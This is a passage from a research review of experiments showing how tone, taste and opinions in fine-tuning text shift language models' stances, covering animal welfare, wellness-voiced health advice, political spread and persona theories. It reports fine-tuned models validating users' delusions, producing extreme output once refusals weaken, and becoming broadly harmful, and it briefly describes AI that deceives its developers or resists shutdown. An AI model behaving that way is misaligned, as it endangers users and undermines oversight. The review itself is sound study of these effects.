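A correlation based on eight issues is imprecise. The pretraining datasets also had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so the study could not show whether models trained on politically different text end up with different views. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as associative, not causal. They also classified documents by position, so a calm argument for higher welfare spending counted the same as an angry one.

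## Matched passages on animal welfare

The experiment with Chinese state media changed facts, claims and praise together, so it could not show what the praise contributed. Brazilek and Dunn tried to separate wording from content by building pairs of short passages meant to differ in a single feature. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research organisation that wants AI models to treat animals with compassion. Their intended readers are animal-welfare campaigners, whose articles may become training text.

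Brazilek and Dunn chose ten features of wording, including emotion words, moral vocabulary and hedging, and built 100 pairs of passages for each. The passages were about 140 characters long and covered 100 topics, such as fish farming, laboratory research and pets. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it. They did this with two base models, Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion weights) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (about 7 billion). They repeated each run with five random seeds, which produced 200 fine-tuned models (10 features × 2 versions × 2 models × 5 seeds).

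They measured a model's stance with 50 questions, each with two prepared answers, one more favourable to animals than the other. They adapted the questions from ANIMA, a benchmark of moral questions about animals from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). One question is whether octopus farms are ethically acceptable. In the first answer, severe harm to highly sentient creatures makes the farms "unethical and inhumane". In the second, the harm is real, but consumer demand makes the farms "ethically defensible enough". Most of the published training examples only describe a scene, so they resemble the test answers much less closely than the training text did in the celebrity experiment.

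### Two abandoned methods

Brazilek and Dunn first tried MAGIC, a method that estimates how much a model's loss on a question would change if one document had been left out of training. It does this by working backwards through every training step. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that, in tests, the estimates were almost exactly right when researchers removed only a small share of the training data.

The method also worked in an earlier study from the same organisation. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, trained a model on 118 passages that animal advocates had added to Wikipedia and 118 random Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten passages most influential for questions about animal welfare came from the advocates.

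With the matched pairs, however, the estimated effects shrank towards zero as the dataset grew from 100 pairs to 1,000, and the largest ones changed direction between versions of the dataset. Brazilek and Dunn think this happened because two passages that differ in only a few words change a model's weights in almost the same way, so the small remaining difference depends mostly on the order of the passages in training.

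Next they fine-tuned models on each group of passages and measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to strongly affect how well the models predicted text about animal welfare, but the effects almost disappeared when Brazilek and Dunn built new pairs with nearly the same animal-welfare vocabulary on both sides. In the original pairs, the moral passages contained words such as "cruelty" where their counterparts had words such as "protocol". The models had learned which words to expect, and this isn't evidence that their stance changed.

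For this reason, on average, 94% of the animal-welfare words that appear in either answer to a test question appear in both. Trying a third measure after two have failed makes a chance finding more likely, but Brazilek and Dunn had good reasons for rejecting the first two, and they ran the final test on two models.

### How the score works

Brazilek and Dunn compare the two answers' average log-probability per token, because each extra token lowers the total and would put longer answers at a disadvantage. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, a 20-token answer totals −27.7 and a 24-token answer totals −33.3. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.39 for both.

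Now suppose each token of the pro-welfare answer has a probability of 0.30, while each token of the other answer still has 0.25. The average log-probabilities are −1.20 and −1.39, and the preference score is their difference, about 0.18. A positive score means the model assigns the pro-welfare answer a higher average log-probability per token.

Before fine-tuning, Llama's average score was 0.774 and Mistral's was 0.594, and each model preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score means the tokens of the pro-welfare answers were typically about 2.2 times as probable as those of the alternatives. The experiment therefore mostly tests what strengthens or weakens a preference the models already had.

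### Results for the ten features

The effect of a feature is the average score of models trained on passages with the feature, minus the average score of models trained on passages without it. All the examples in the table are about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Feature | Example with the feature | Example without it | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
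| Certainty | Sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal | Data suggest its "possible presence" | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | "A moral duty" to free animals | "A protocol" to free animals | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | A "trembling, frightened" animal | A "motionless" animal | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative stance | A rescuer's "impressive quick action" | Action within the standard response time | +0.164* | +0.039 |
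| Narrative structure | A rescue told step by step | The same scene as a list of static facts | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Harm intensity | An animal bleeding from deep cuts | An animal resting without distress | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Temporal proximity | "Right now" | "Years ago" | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| Perspective | "I opened the vent panel" | "The crew member opened the vent panel" | +0.003 | Not significant |
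| Concreteness | Cold steel and scraping claws | "Movement within the duct system" | −0.064* | −0.072* |
| Hedging | An animal "possibly trapped" | An animal that sensors confirm is there | −0.142* | −0.095* |

Seven features moved Llama towards the pro-welfare answer, and four of them (moral vocabulary, narrative structure, harm intensity and temporal proximity) also had a significant effect on Mistral. Hedging and concrete sensory detail moved both models away from it. Certainty, emotion words and evaluative stance had much smaller effects on Mistral than on Llama. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 short passages are barely enough to shift a model of that size.

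The p-values come from comparing five seeds. They indicate that training again on the same passages would probably give similar results on the same 50 questions, but they don't measure how much the results would vary with other passages or questions. Running ten tests per model also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. All nine significant Llama effects would remain significant at this threshold. On Mistral, harm intensity and concreteness would remain significant and temporal proximity would be borderline, but moral vocabulary (p = 0.049), narrative structure and hedging would not be significant.

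### Why many models ended below their starting point

A feature can have a positive effect in the table even if training on passages with that feature made a model less favourable to animals than it was before. Training on emotional passages lowered Llama's score from 0.774 to 0.656, but training on their unemotional counterparts lowered it further, to 0.485. The positive effect of emotion words is the difference between the two final scores. Of the seven features with positive effects, only moral vocabulary, evaluative stance and harm intensity raised Llama above its starting score, to 0.891, 0.863 and 0.829 respectively.

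Brazilek and Dunn argue that Llama's original preference came from a vast range of pretraining text, and that training on 100 short, similar passages replaced some of that breadth with a narrow pattern, even when the passages were sympathetic to animals. Independent work makes this plausible. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) attributes a detectable bias in fine-tuned models to overfitting on narrow data, and reports that mixing in some ordinary pretraining text reduces it. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found in *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) that ordinary helpfulness training can also weaken a model's stance on animals. Mistral lost less than Llama, and most of its fine-tuned versions finished at or slightly above its starting score, which was lower than Llama's.

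The score may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with animals. Fine-tuning on any 100 short passages might make a small model less sensitive to the difference between two answers, which would move the score towards zero without any change in its judgements about animals. Even at a score of 0.485, the model typically gave the tokens of the pro-welfare answers about 1.6 times the probability of those in the alternatives. Training further copies of the model on 100 passages about an unrelated subject, such as water tariffs, would show how much of the fall comes from fine-tuning itself.

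Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They fine-tuned ten models on sets of short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set was written from the perspective of someone with a particular belief about themselves. They then used length-normalised scores to measure which of six replies a model favoured in new situations. They also trained copies of three of the models on emotionally neutral reactions. These copies chose replies expressing self-worth 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before this training, so neutral training text can shift scores considerably.

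### What else differs within a pair

Brazilek and Dunn think the seven features with positive effects all make the writer's position visible, whereas hedged and sensory passages leave it unclear. In their words, "when fine-tuning data asserts a position, the model learns the position." If the published examples are typical, this explanation fits the moral vocabulary feature well. One passage in that pair calls neglecting trapped animals a form of cruelty, and the other gives contamination risk as the reason for freeing them. Training on passages like the first exposes a model to explicit moral claims about animals. If the model later prefers an answer that condemns octopus farming, it may be extending those claims to a new case rather than picking up a tone.

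The harm intensity pair describes two different events, because one animal is bleeding and the other is unhurt. The passages in the emotion pair also differ in their facts, because only one describes the animal as afraid. Whether animals can suffer is relevant to whether farming them is wrong, so a model that moved towards the pro-welfare answer after reading about many frightened animals might be responding to evidence.

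The evaluative pair is the most similar to the tariff articles and their approving adjectives, because "impressive" and "admirable" praise the rescuer without making a claim about animals. But the praised rescue was also quick, while the other only met the standard response time. Praising a rescue also implies that the animal was worth rescuing. The evaluative feature had one of the larger effects on Llama, but its effect on Mistral was small and not significant.

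The passages in the perspective pair differ only in that "I" replaces "the crew member". This is the cleanest of the ten comparisons, and it had no detectable effect on either model. The temporal pair changes little besides the date and tense, and its effect was 0.069 on both models. When a rescue happened is irrelevant to the ethics of octopus farming, so this result is a better candidate for carry-over than most of the larger effects. However, the pair tests the timing of an event rather than approval or emotion.

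An explanation based on visible positions works less well for several other features. In both the narrative and the sensory examples, neither version contains an opinion about animals. The explanation therefore gives no reason for the passage about movement in a duct to do better than its counterpart about scraping claws.

Certainty and hedging are also nearly the same feature with the labels reversed, since both pairs contrast a confirmed animal with a possible one. The confident passages had an advantage of 0.192 in one comparison and 0.142 in the other on Llama, but 0.013 and 0.095 on Mistral. Two versions of one contrast should give similar results, so the Mistral results probably depend heavily on the particular passages.

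### Assertive training and assertive answers

The test answers differ in style as well as in stance. In all three published examples, the pro-welfare answer describes a harm and draws a conclusion with "so", while the alternative concedes the harm and continues with "but". The pro-welfare answers also use stronger language, such as "highly sentient" where the alternative has "sentient". Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers tend to be more declarative and the alternatives more concessive.

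This could produce some of the results without any change in the model's stance. The published hedged passage has a clause beginning with "though". Training on 100 passages like it may make a model more likely to follow a claim with a qualification, which would raise the probability of the "but" answer on any subject. Training on confident passages could favour the "so" answer in the same way.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. It used six surface features, covering negation, hedging and length, and was right 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, against 50% for guessing. Style is also a clue in Brazilek and Dunn's three published questions, where the word "but" would identify the less favourable answer every time.

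Dividing by length does not remove this problem. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a correction for answers that a model finds likely whatever the question. It replaces the log-probability of the answer with

log p(answer | question) − log p(answer).

A general tendency towards assertive sentences would raise both terms and largely cancel out. Brazilek and Dunn report only the length-normalised score, without this correction. However, the correction could also hide a real change, because training that shifted a model's judgements against octopus farming might make a sentence condemning it more probable even without the question. A better approach would be to reverse the styles in half of the test questions, for example by offering "Closing octopus farms would cost jobs, but farming octopuses is wrong" as the pro-welfare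 answer. Brazilek and Dunn propose balancing the sentence structure in future work.

Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that resemblance to the training text matters but may not explain the whole effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, they divided the test items into thirds by how much more the target reply resembled the training text than the other five replies did. After training, models chose the target reply 39 percentage points more often in the third where this difference was largest, and 15 points more often in the third where it was smallest. The animal-welfare effects could similarly be a mixture of style and stance, but Brazilek and Dunn's test cannot measure how much each contributes.

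### The advice to campaigners

Brazilek and Dunn advise people whose writing may become training text to "assert a position, do not just describe a scene". They recommend moral and emotional words, an immediate time frame, direct descriptions of harm, and statements such as "The animals suffer" instead of "the animals may suffer". They consider the choice between first and third person unimportant.

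Earlier results from the same organisation fit this advice poorly. In the Wikipedia study, the most influential edits contained concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027, while politicians' brief statements of position ranked low. The two findings do not strictly conflict. Brazilek and colleagues measured how well a model predicted text about animal welfare, and a dated commitment is a different kind of detail from a sensory one such as the feel of cold steel.

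Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that resembled institutional reports. The documents deliberately avoided moral imperatives and presented animal welfare as something competent organisations naturally consider. This model scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions with compassionate answers. The first model was trained on about 27 times as many tokens on the subject, so the comparison cannot show which style works better. The result does suggest that training text can promote concern for animals without stating what is right.

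The evidence for this advice comes from one preprint, which used two fairly small base models and very short passages. None of the fine-tuned models was an assistant that people consult about what to eat or how to treat a pet, and none had to write an answer in its own words. Some of the advice would also change what a campaigner claims. Replacing "may suffer" with "suffer" presents a possibility as a fact, which the scientific evidence may not justify for animals whose capacity to suffer is uncertain.

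## Training on tone, taste and narrow opinions

Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned base models and measured the probability the models assigned to prepared answers, whereas Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI assistant, and studied the answers it wrote. Each of Graham and colleagues' datasets has 50 to 200 questions and answers on one subject, such as food safety, economics or music. The answers differ mainly in tone in a few of their comparisons, but in most they express different opinions or tastes. Those comparisons show how far a narrow view spreads to subjects not covered in the training text.

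### Accurate advice in a wellness voice

The comparison closest to a test of tone uses 100 questions about food safety. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, answered each question in three ways: accurately in a plain scientific voice, accurately in the voice of "a polished wellness publication", and falsely in a pseudoscientific style. For example, the plain answer about how bacteria grow in food discusses temperature, acidity and moisture in technical terms. The wellness answer gives the same temperature danger zone but describes keeping food "safe and wholesome". The false answer recommends trusting one's senses over thermometers.

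Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then gave each copy 40 prompts in which a user described a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy. A separate GPT-4.1 judge scored each reply from 0 (fully validating the delusion) to 1 (fully pushing back).

| Training answers | Pushback against delusions | Change in credulity score on control questions |
|---|---|---|
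| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 | – |
| Accurate, plain voice | 0.82 | −0.27 |
| Accurate, wellness voice | 0.58 | +0.27 |
| False, pseudoscientific voice | 0.10 | +0.59 |

The two accurate sets ended 0.24 apart. In one prompt, a user blamed a 5G tower for "intrusive thoughts". The original model firmly corrected the idea, whereas the copy with the wellness voice said it was "completely understandable" that the user wanted to take decisive action. That reply could encourage someone to act on the delusion, so the two models differ in more than tone.

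The last column comes from a second measure, which runs from 0 for rigorously scientific answers to 1 for credulous ones. The wellness voice raised this score by 0.48 on health questions and 0.53 on architecture, but also by 0.27 on control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills. The judge is instructed to look for warm, aspirational or "wellness-coded" language, so a cosy answer about jigsaw puzzles could score as credulous even if it made no doubtful claims. Pushback is a better measure because it concerns how the reply responds to the user's belief, although a judge might also mistake sympathy for agreement.

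The two accurate sets also differ slightly in content. The wellness answer about bacteria leaves out the technical limits on acidity and adds personal habits, such as following a two-hour rule "religiously". Claude's instructions also included a precautionary outlook, which is an attitude to risk as well as a tone. Pushback fell even further, to 0.51, in a copy trained on right-leaning business advice with no wellness language. Graham and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.74 to 0.58 would reappear in a second run. The experiment is still the best evidence so far that the voice of accurate text can change how a model responds when someone's health is at stake.

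Another set of 50 answers advertised food supplements. Research supported every claim, but the answers emphasised whatever favoured the product and ended by inviting the user to buy it. Pushback fell to 0.59. The selection of facts changed along with the tone, as it does in most real advertising.

### Opinions about economics and work

For the economics datasets, Claude answered 200 technical questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and Claude's instructions ruled out political parties, politicians and moralistic language. On the question of what governments should tax, the right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital do large economic damage, while the left-leaning answer is that taxing capital income and wealth is essential to a progressive system. These answers make different claims, so a model that learns to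 give either one has learned an opinion.

Graham and colleagues measured how that opinion spread with a simple difference. For a question p and a scale k,

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model),

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. On the political scale, 0 is strongly right-leaning and 1 strongly left-leaning. If the original model averages 0.55 on a question and the fine-tuned one 0.40, the shift is −0.15, a move to the right. The questions covered ten subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, the environment and moral reasoning.

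| Training answers | Number | Average shift over ten subjects | Shift on moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Preference for country music | 100 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
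| Preference for pop, indie and hip-hop | 100 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Reverence for classical music | about 150 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Openness to all music | about 150 | +0.16 | +0.21 |

Answers to the control questions moved by only −0.02 after training on right-leaning economics and +0.05 after training on left-leaning economics, so the shifts on other questions do not come from a general change in how the model writes. The moral reasoning scores measure only the political lean of an answer to a moral question, and two answers can lean differently while reaching the same verdict on the act.

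The business advice covers questions such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank, which a real firm might well want an assistant to discuss. Another practical set contains 50 answers to questions about managing staff, which tend to trace individual complaints to structural causes. Training on these answers produced an average shift about 90% as large as training on the left-leaning economics set did. A company that trained a model on either practical set could change the model's views on criminal justice without knowing it.

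All these answers are machine-written, so Graham and colleagues also tested human writing, using question-and-answer pages taken directly from American think tanks. Right-leaning pages produced an average shift of −0.07 and left-leaning ones +0.11, so human writing has the same kind of effect. This test of spread is weaker, because the pages are openly political and some of the left-leaning ones discuss criminal justice.

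Some copies also gave extreme answers. On 85 prompts that invited far-right views, such as questions about race and intelligence, the average extremity score was 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 after training on balanced economics, and 0.40 after training on right-leaning economics. More than half of the rise to 0.40 therefore appeared without any right-leaning opinion in the data. Fine-tuning on almost any text can weaken a model's learned refusals, which probably explains a good part of the extreme output.

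### Taste in music

The first pair of music datasets contains short, casual answers about which songs and artists the speaker likes, with no mention of a party or policy. Before training, GPT-4.1's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German questionnaire that matches voters to parties, agreed most with the Greens, at 86%. After training on the preference for country music, its answers agreed most with the far-right AfD, at 89%.

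These answers state preferences in evaluative language. Asked what to play for children, the country fan recommends "Real songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy", where "filthy" is a moral judgement about other music. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of liking Johnny Cash from the effect of disapproving of modern lyrics. Another set of answers, in which the speaker named the same favourites without praise or contempt, would help to separate them.

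Graham and colleagues chose the tastes because they expected them to be associated with politics. To check this association, they had six language models from different companies classify the music answers and the options of a separate test as left- or right-leaning, without seeing the intended labels. The models' answers matched those labels 92% of the time, which shows that the stereotype is common in the text that models learn from, but not how country fans actually vote.

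The second pair of datasets is about musical taste in general. One speaker reveres classical music and looks down on casual listeners, and the other thinks no kind of music is superior. Training on the snobbish answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08). This pattern would make sense if the model had learned to sound like a professor with old-fashioned manners, who might well care about conservation. A single good or bad association with classical music would not move the two topics in opposite directions.

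### Examples in the prompt

Graham and colleagues also tried showing the original model a few of these answers instead of training it on them. They put five randomly chosen answers in its instructions and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning.

Results on other subjects depended on whether the answers leaned left or right. Five left-leaning answers in the prompt produced an average shift of about +0.15, compared with +0.20 after fine-tuning, and the two methods had the same effect on moral reasoning. Five right-leaning answers produced almost no average shift (−0.01), whereas fine-tuning on the full set produced about −0.20. Prompting takes little compute and can give an early indication of some side effects, but the absence of a shift under prompting does not rule out one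 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used much more text, because the model saw 200 answers four times each instead of five answers once.

### Does an assistant's tone weaken the effect?

To vary tone in the economics experiment, Claude rewrote each academic answer in the plain, conversational style of a chatbot, with instructions to keep every argument and claim. When a language model judged written answers from the copies trained on these sets, the conversational sets had weaker effects than the academic ones.

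Other tests gave different results. In one, the models chose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer to each of 159 questions, and a program counted the letters they picked. In another, they responded to the Political Compass Test's 62 propositions, and their level of agreement determined their scores on an economic and a social axis. Negative economic scores are left-wing, and the original model scored −8.38.

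| Measure | Right, academic | Right, conversational | Left, academic | Left, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift according to the judge | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Change in share of left-leaning choices | −0.27 | −0.37 | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Economic score on the Political Compass | −4.00 | +1.38 | −10.00 | −8.75 |

For right-leaning opinions, the conversational tone had the smaller effect on the judge's scores but the larger effect on both of the other measures. So whether an assistant's tone weakens the spread of an opinion depends on how the spread is measured. Perhaps the conversational copy still wrote balanced-sounding prose when it could answer freely, which the multiple-choice format prevented.

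Models tend to favour the first option in a multiple-choice question, and training on right-leaning academic answers strengthened this bias. Graham and colleagues corrected for it by showing every question in both orders. With the right-leaning option always first, the shift for the copy trained on those answers would have been −0.38 instead of −0.27. After the correction, the share of left-leaning choices on moral questions was 72% for the original model, 35% after training on right-leaning academic answers and 88% after training on left-leaning ones. Three judges from other model families also reproduced the pattern of shifts in written answers almost exactly.

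The effect is smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Its average shift was −0.04 after training on right-leaning economics, +0.09 after left-leaning economics and −0.06 after balanced economics, so the balanced set moved it further right than the right-leaning set did. In the multiple-choice test the order was as expected, with 21% left-leaning choices after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training. The direction of the effect therefore seems to hold across the two models, but its size in one model poorly predicts its size in another.

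### Evolution in the style of Trump's tweets

The training answers in the economics and music sets contain opinions, but a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk tried to change style alone. The fellow used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The same model then labelled nearly all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral.

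The researcher fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on Wallace's original text, another on a version rewritten as imitation tweets, and a third on an equal mixture of the two. Each copy took the Political Compass Test ten times. The copy trained on the imitation tweets became significantly more authoritarian. The copy trained on the mixture also became more authoritarian, but less so.

GPT-4o-mini may have passed traits to GPT-4.1 through the rewritten essay. Language models can do this even when the text never mentions those traits, which researchers call *subliminal learning*, and the two models come from the same company. The copy trained on Wallace's own words controls for the subject of evolution but not for GPT-4o-mini's influence. A better control would have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the essay in another style, such as a cookery writer's. Graham and colleagues reduced this risk in their own experiments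 by having Claude write the training answers for GPT-4.1.

Scores on the political test also shift easily. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that prompt wording and fine-tuning each affect a model's scores, and that the two interact. Some shifts can still be meaningful. In one of the paper's comparisons, fine-tuning on the target dataset clearly changed a Gemma model's social score, while fine-tuning on a control dataset barely changed it. But the Trump experiment would be more convincing if the result had also appeared in free answers or on a different questionnaire.

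Even if the effect is real, it may be weak evidence about tone in general. Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world, so a model that recognises his style has already learned his views, whereas the adjectives "wretched" and "dismal" in the water tariff articles don't point to any particular person. A weaker version of the effect could still occur with anonymous writers, because style carries some political information. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* cites research in which conservatives favoured noun-based constructions, and other research that inferred people's ideology from their non-political social media posts.

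### Favourite sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, ran a similar experiment using training data that expressed a taste but had no particular style. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 99 examples in which it named a sports team from the American South as its favourite. Another copy learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and he registered nine political questions in advance.

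Both copies' answers changed in much the same way, so the team's region made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 5, and both new copies often rated theirs at 0. Both also became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one.

A loss of coherence may explain much of this. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the new copies spread theirs more widely. Terry asked the copies to explain their most surprising ratings. One that had given gay marriage 1 out of 9 called marriage equality a basic human right. Another explained its support for abortion with a sentence about tacos. These answers look more like noise than consistent opinions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that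 such a loss of ability can look like a real change in behaviour on common tests.

Country music is still a useful comparison because the music answers describe a recognisable person who gives reasons and looks down on other tastes. Terry's examples repeat one question and name a different favourite team each time without giving reasons, so the 99 answers together don't describe a believable person. If a taste changes a model's political views by suggesting a certain kind of person, the sports data gave the model very little evidence of what that person was like.

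### The persona account

Marks and colleagues put forward this persona explanation, in which each training answer is evidence about who is speaking. An example with invented numbers shows why a little text might be enough. Suppose that before training, a model treats its answers as 99 times more likely to come from a scientist than from a wellness writer. If the wellness writer is three times as likely as the scientist to give each training answer, five answers multiply the odds in the wellness writer's favor by 3⁵, or 243, making the wellness writer more than twice as likely as the scientist. Real training does not perform this calculation exactly, but on this account its effect is similar. The model would then answer questions about chemotherapy as a wellness writer might, although no training answer mentioned cancer.

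The most striking support comes from an experiment by Betley and co-workers, which Marks and colleagues discuss. A model trained to use outdated names for birds later stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true around 1880. Imitating a nineteenth-century speaker would explain this answer well. A learned valence or a link between single words cannot easily explain it, because old bird names are neither good nor bad and contain no word that suggests the number 38.

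Graham and colleagues saw similar patterns when they read their models' answers. The copy trained on right-leaning academic economics engaged with claims about race and intelligence when a prompt presented them academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The copy trained on false food advice accepted almost anything framed as a challenge to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right. Each pattern fits a type of person better than a position on a left–right scale. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that training on unpopular aesthetic tastes made several models broadly harmful, a result first seen after training on insecure code. He ran further tests and identified the unpopularity of the tastes as the cause. A model may associate unpopular tastes with an antisocial speaker, even though the text about them contains nothing dangerous.

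Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity inside a model that control character traits, which are a possible mechanism. Graham and colleagues suggest that future work test whether the wellness voice or the country-music answers activate such a pattern, and whether suppressing it restores the original views.

### Testing how far a persona spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed a more specific version with a measurable prediction. They suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour even when its instructions ask for another character. They predict that training under instructions that already evoke the default persona will change behaviour everywhere, while training under instructions for a very different character will have a more local effect.

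They trained 120 models, combining two base systems, four behaviours and 15 sets of instructions. In one behaviour, the model learned to mention goblins in every answer. For each model they calculated

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training instructions − average rate under other instructions.

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the instructions used in training and 30% under others, its narrowness is 60 percentage points. Before training, the researchers also measured how much each set of instructions shifted the model's internal activity from its activity under the default. The larger the shift, the narrower the behaviour later was, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

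Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance deliberately by training a model to respond as it would by default even when instructed to be playful. Afterwards, they taught it new behaviours under those playful instructions. Flattery of the user spread much more widely, and narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6. But narrowness also fell, to between 11 and 14, when they matched the playful responses to those of other characters, such as an angel, so some of the effect may come from the extra stage of training. The experiments also measure spread from one set of instructions to another, so they don't test whether a tone learned on one subject affects verdicts on a different subject.

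Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did study spread across subjects, using two open faults: unsafe advice and excessive flattery. They trained five models on bad answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the fault appeared there and in another, such as home repairs. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

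where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and α and β are constants for that pair of domains. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. A model at 84% for medicine would be at 50% for repairs.

For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted different models and training settings. A line fitted without one model predicted that model's results very well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). There were clear exceptions, such as one model whose unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medicine much less than in the others. The line is useful to a developer who already knows which fault to look for and has measured it in both domains, but a developer could not use it to discover that a dataset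 about country music will change a model's views on immigration.

### What the persona account does not explain

Some of Graham and colleagues' own results don't fit the account well. On prompts that invited far-left views, training on right-leaning economics raised extremity from 0.11 to 0.31, close to the 0.37 produced by left-leaning economics. Free-market economists are unlikely to defend violent revolution, so a general weakening of refusals is a simpler explanation.

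Their models also came to prefer literal directions that matched the political leaning of their training text. After right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 chose starboard over port 58% of the time, up from 47%. After left-leaning economics, it chose to turn right in 36% of questions, down from 45%. Conservative views don't include a preference for physically turning right, so this looks like an association between words. It shows that one dataset can affect a model in more than one way.

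A larger difficulty is that the account can explain opposite results. Training on snobbish music answers moved the model left on the environment, which fits the persona of an environmentally minded professor, but a move to the right would have fit a traditionalist professor just as well. Either result therefore gives the account little support. To test it, researchers would need to write down the expected persona and its views before training, as Terry did, though his prediction failed.

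*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread of harmful behaviour depends on the training data and can be predicted from how the base model represents that data. It rejects the persona explanation. The two views may be compatible in practice, since a model could represent texts as similar because the same kind of person writes them. They would lead to different predictions for texts that are similar in some other way.

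Superficial features of the data, such as answer length, can also affect results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained the apparent effect. Rewriting an answer in another tone usually changes its length, so experiments on tone need to control for length.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) provide many more cases for testing these theories. They used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but change a model's behaviour in one of eight chosen ways. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Because the searches targeted such datasets, their number is weak evidence of how often normal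 training text has side effects.

In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read samples of the data correctly picked a behaviour it induced, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A strong language model was right in 86%, although much of its success came from repeatedly naming one common side effect. Some effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the same data, and they note that Betley and co-workers had also observed this. A theory that assigns a persona to each dataset would have to explain why the same text produces that persona only some of the time.

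## Descriptions of AI in pretraining text

The experiments on tone, taste and narrow opinions all started from pretrained models. Controlling how a subject is portrayed from the start of pretraining costs much more, because each version of the text needs its own pretraining run. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models this way, at about $35,000 each, and varied how the text portrayed AI systems.

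They were testing an idea called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want, for instance by deceiving them or resisting being switched off. Ordinary training text contains many descriptions of such systems, both in fiction, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills members of its crew, and in technical papers on deceptive models. A model trained on these descriptions and then told that it is an AI may predict that an AI would misbehave, and so misbehave itself.

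### Four versions of the training text

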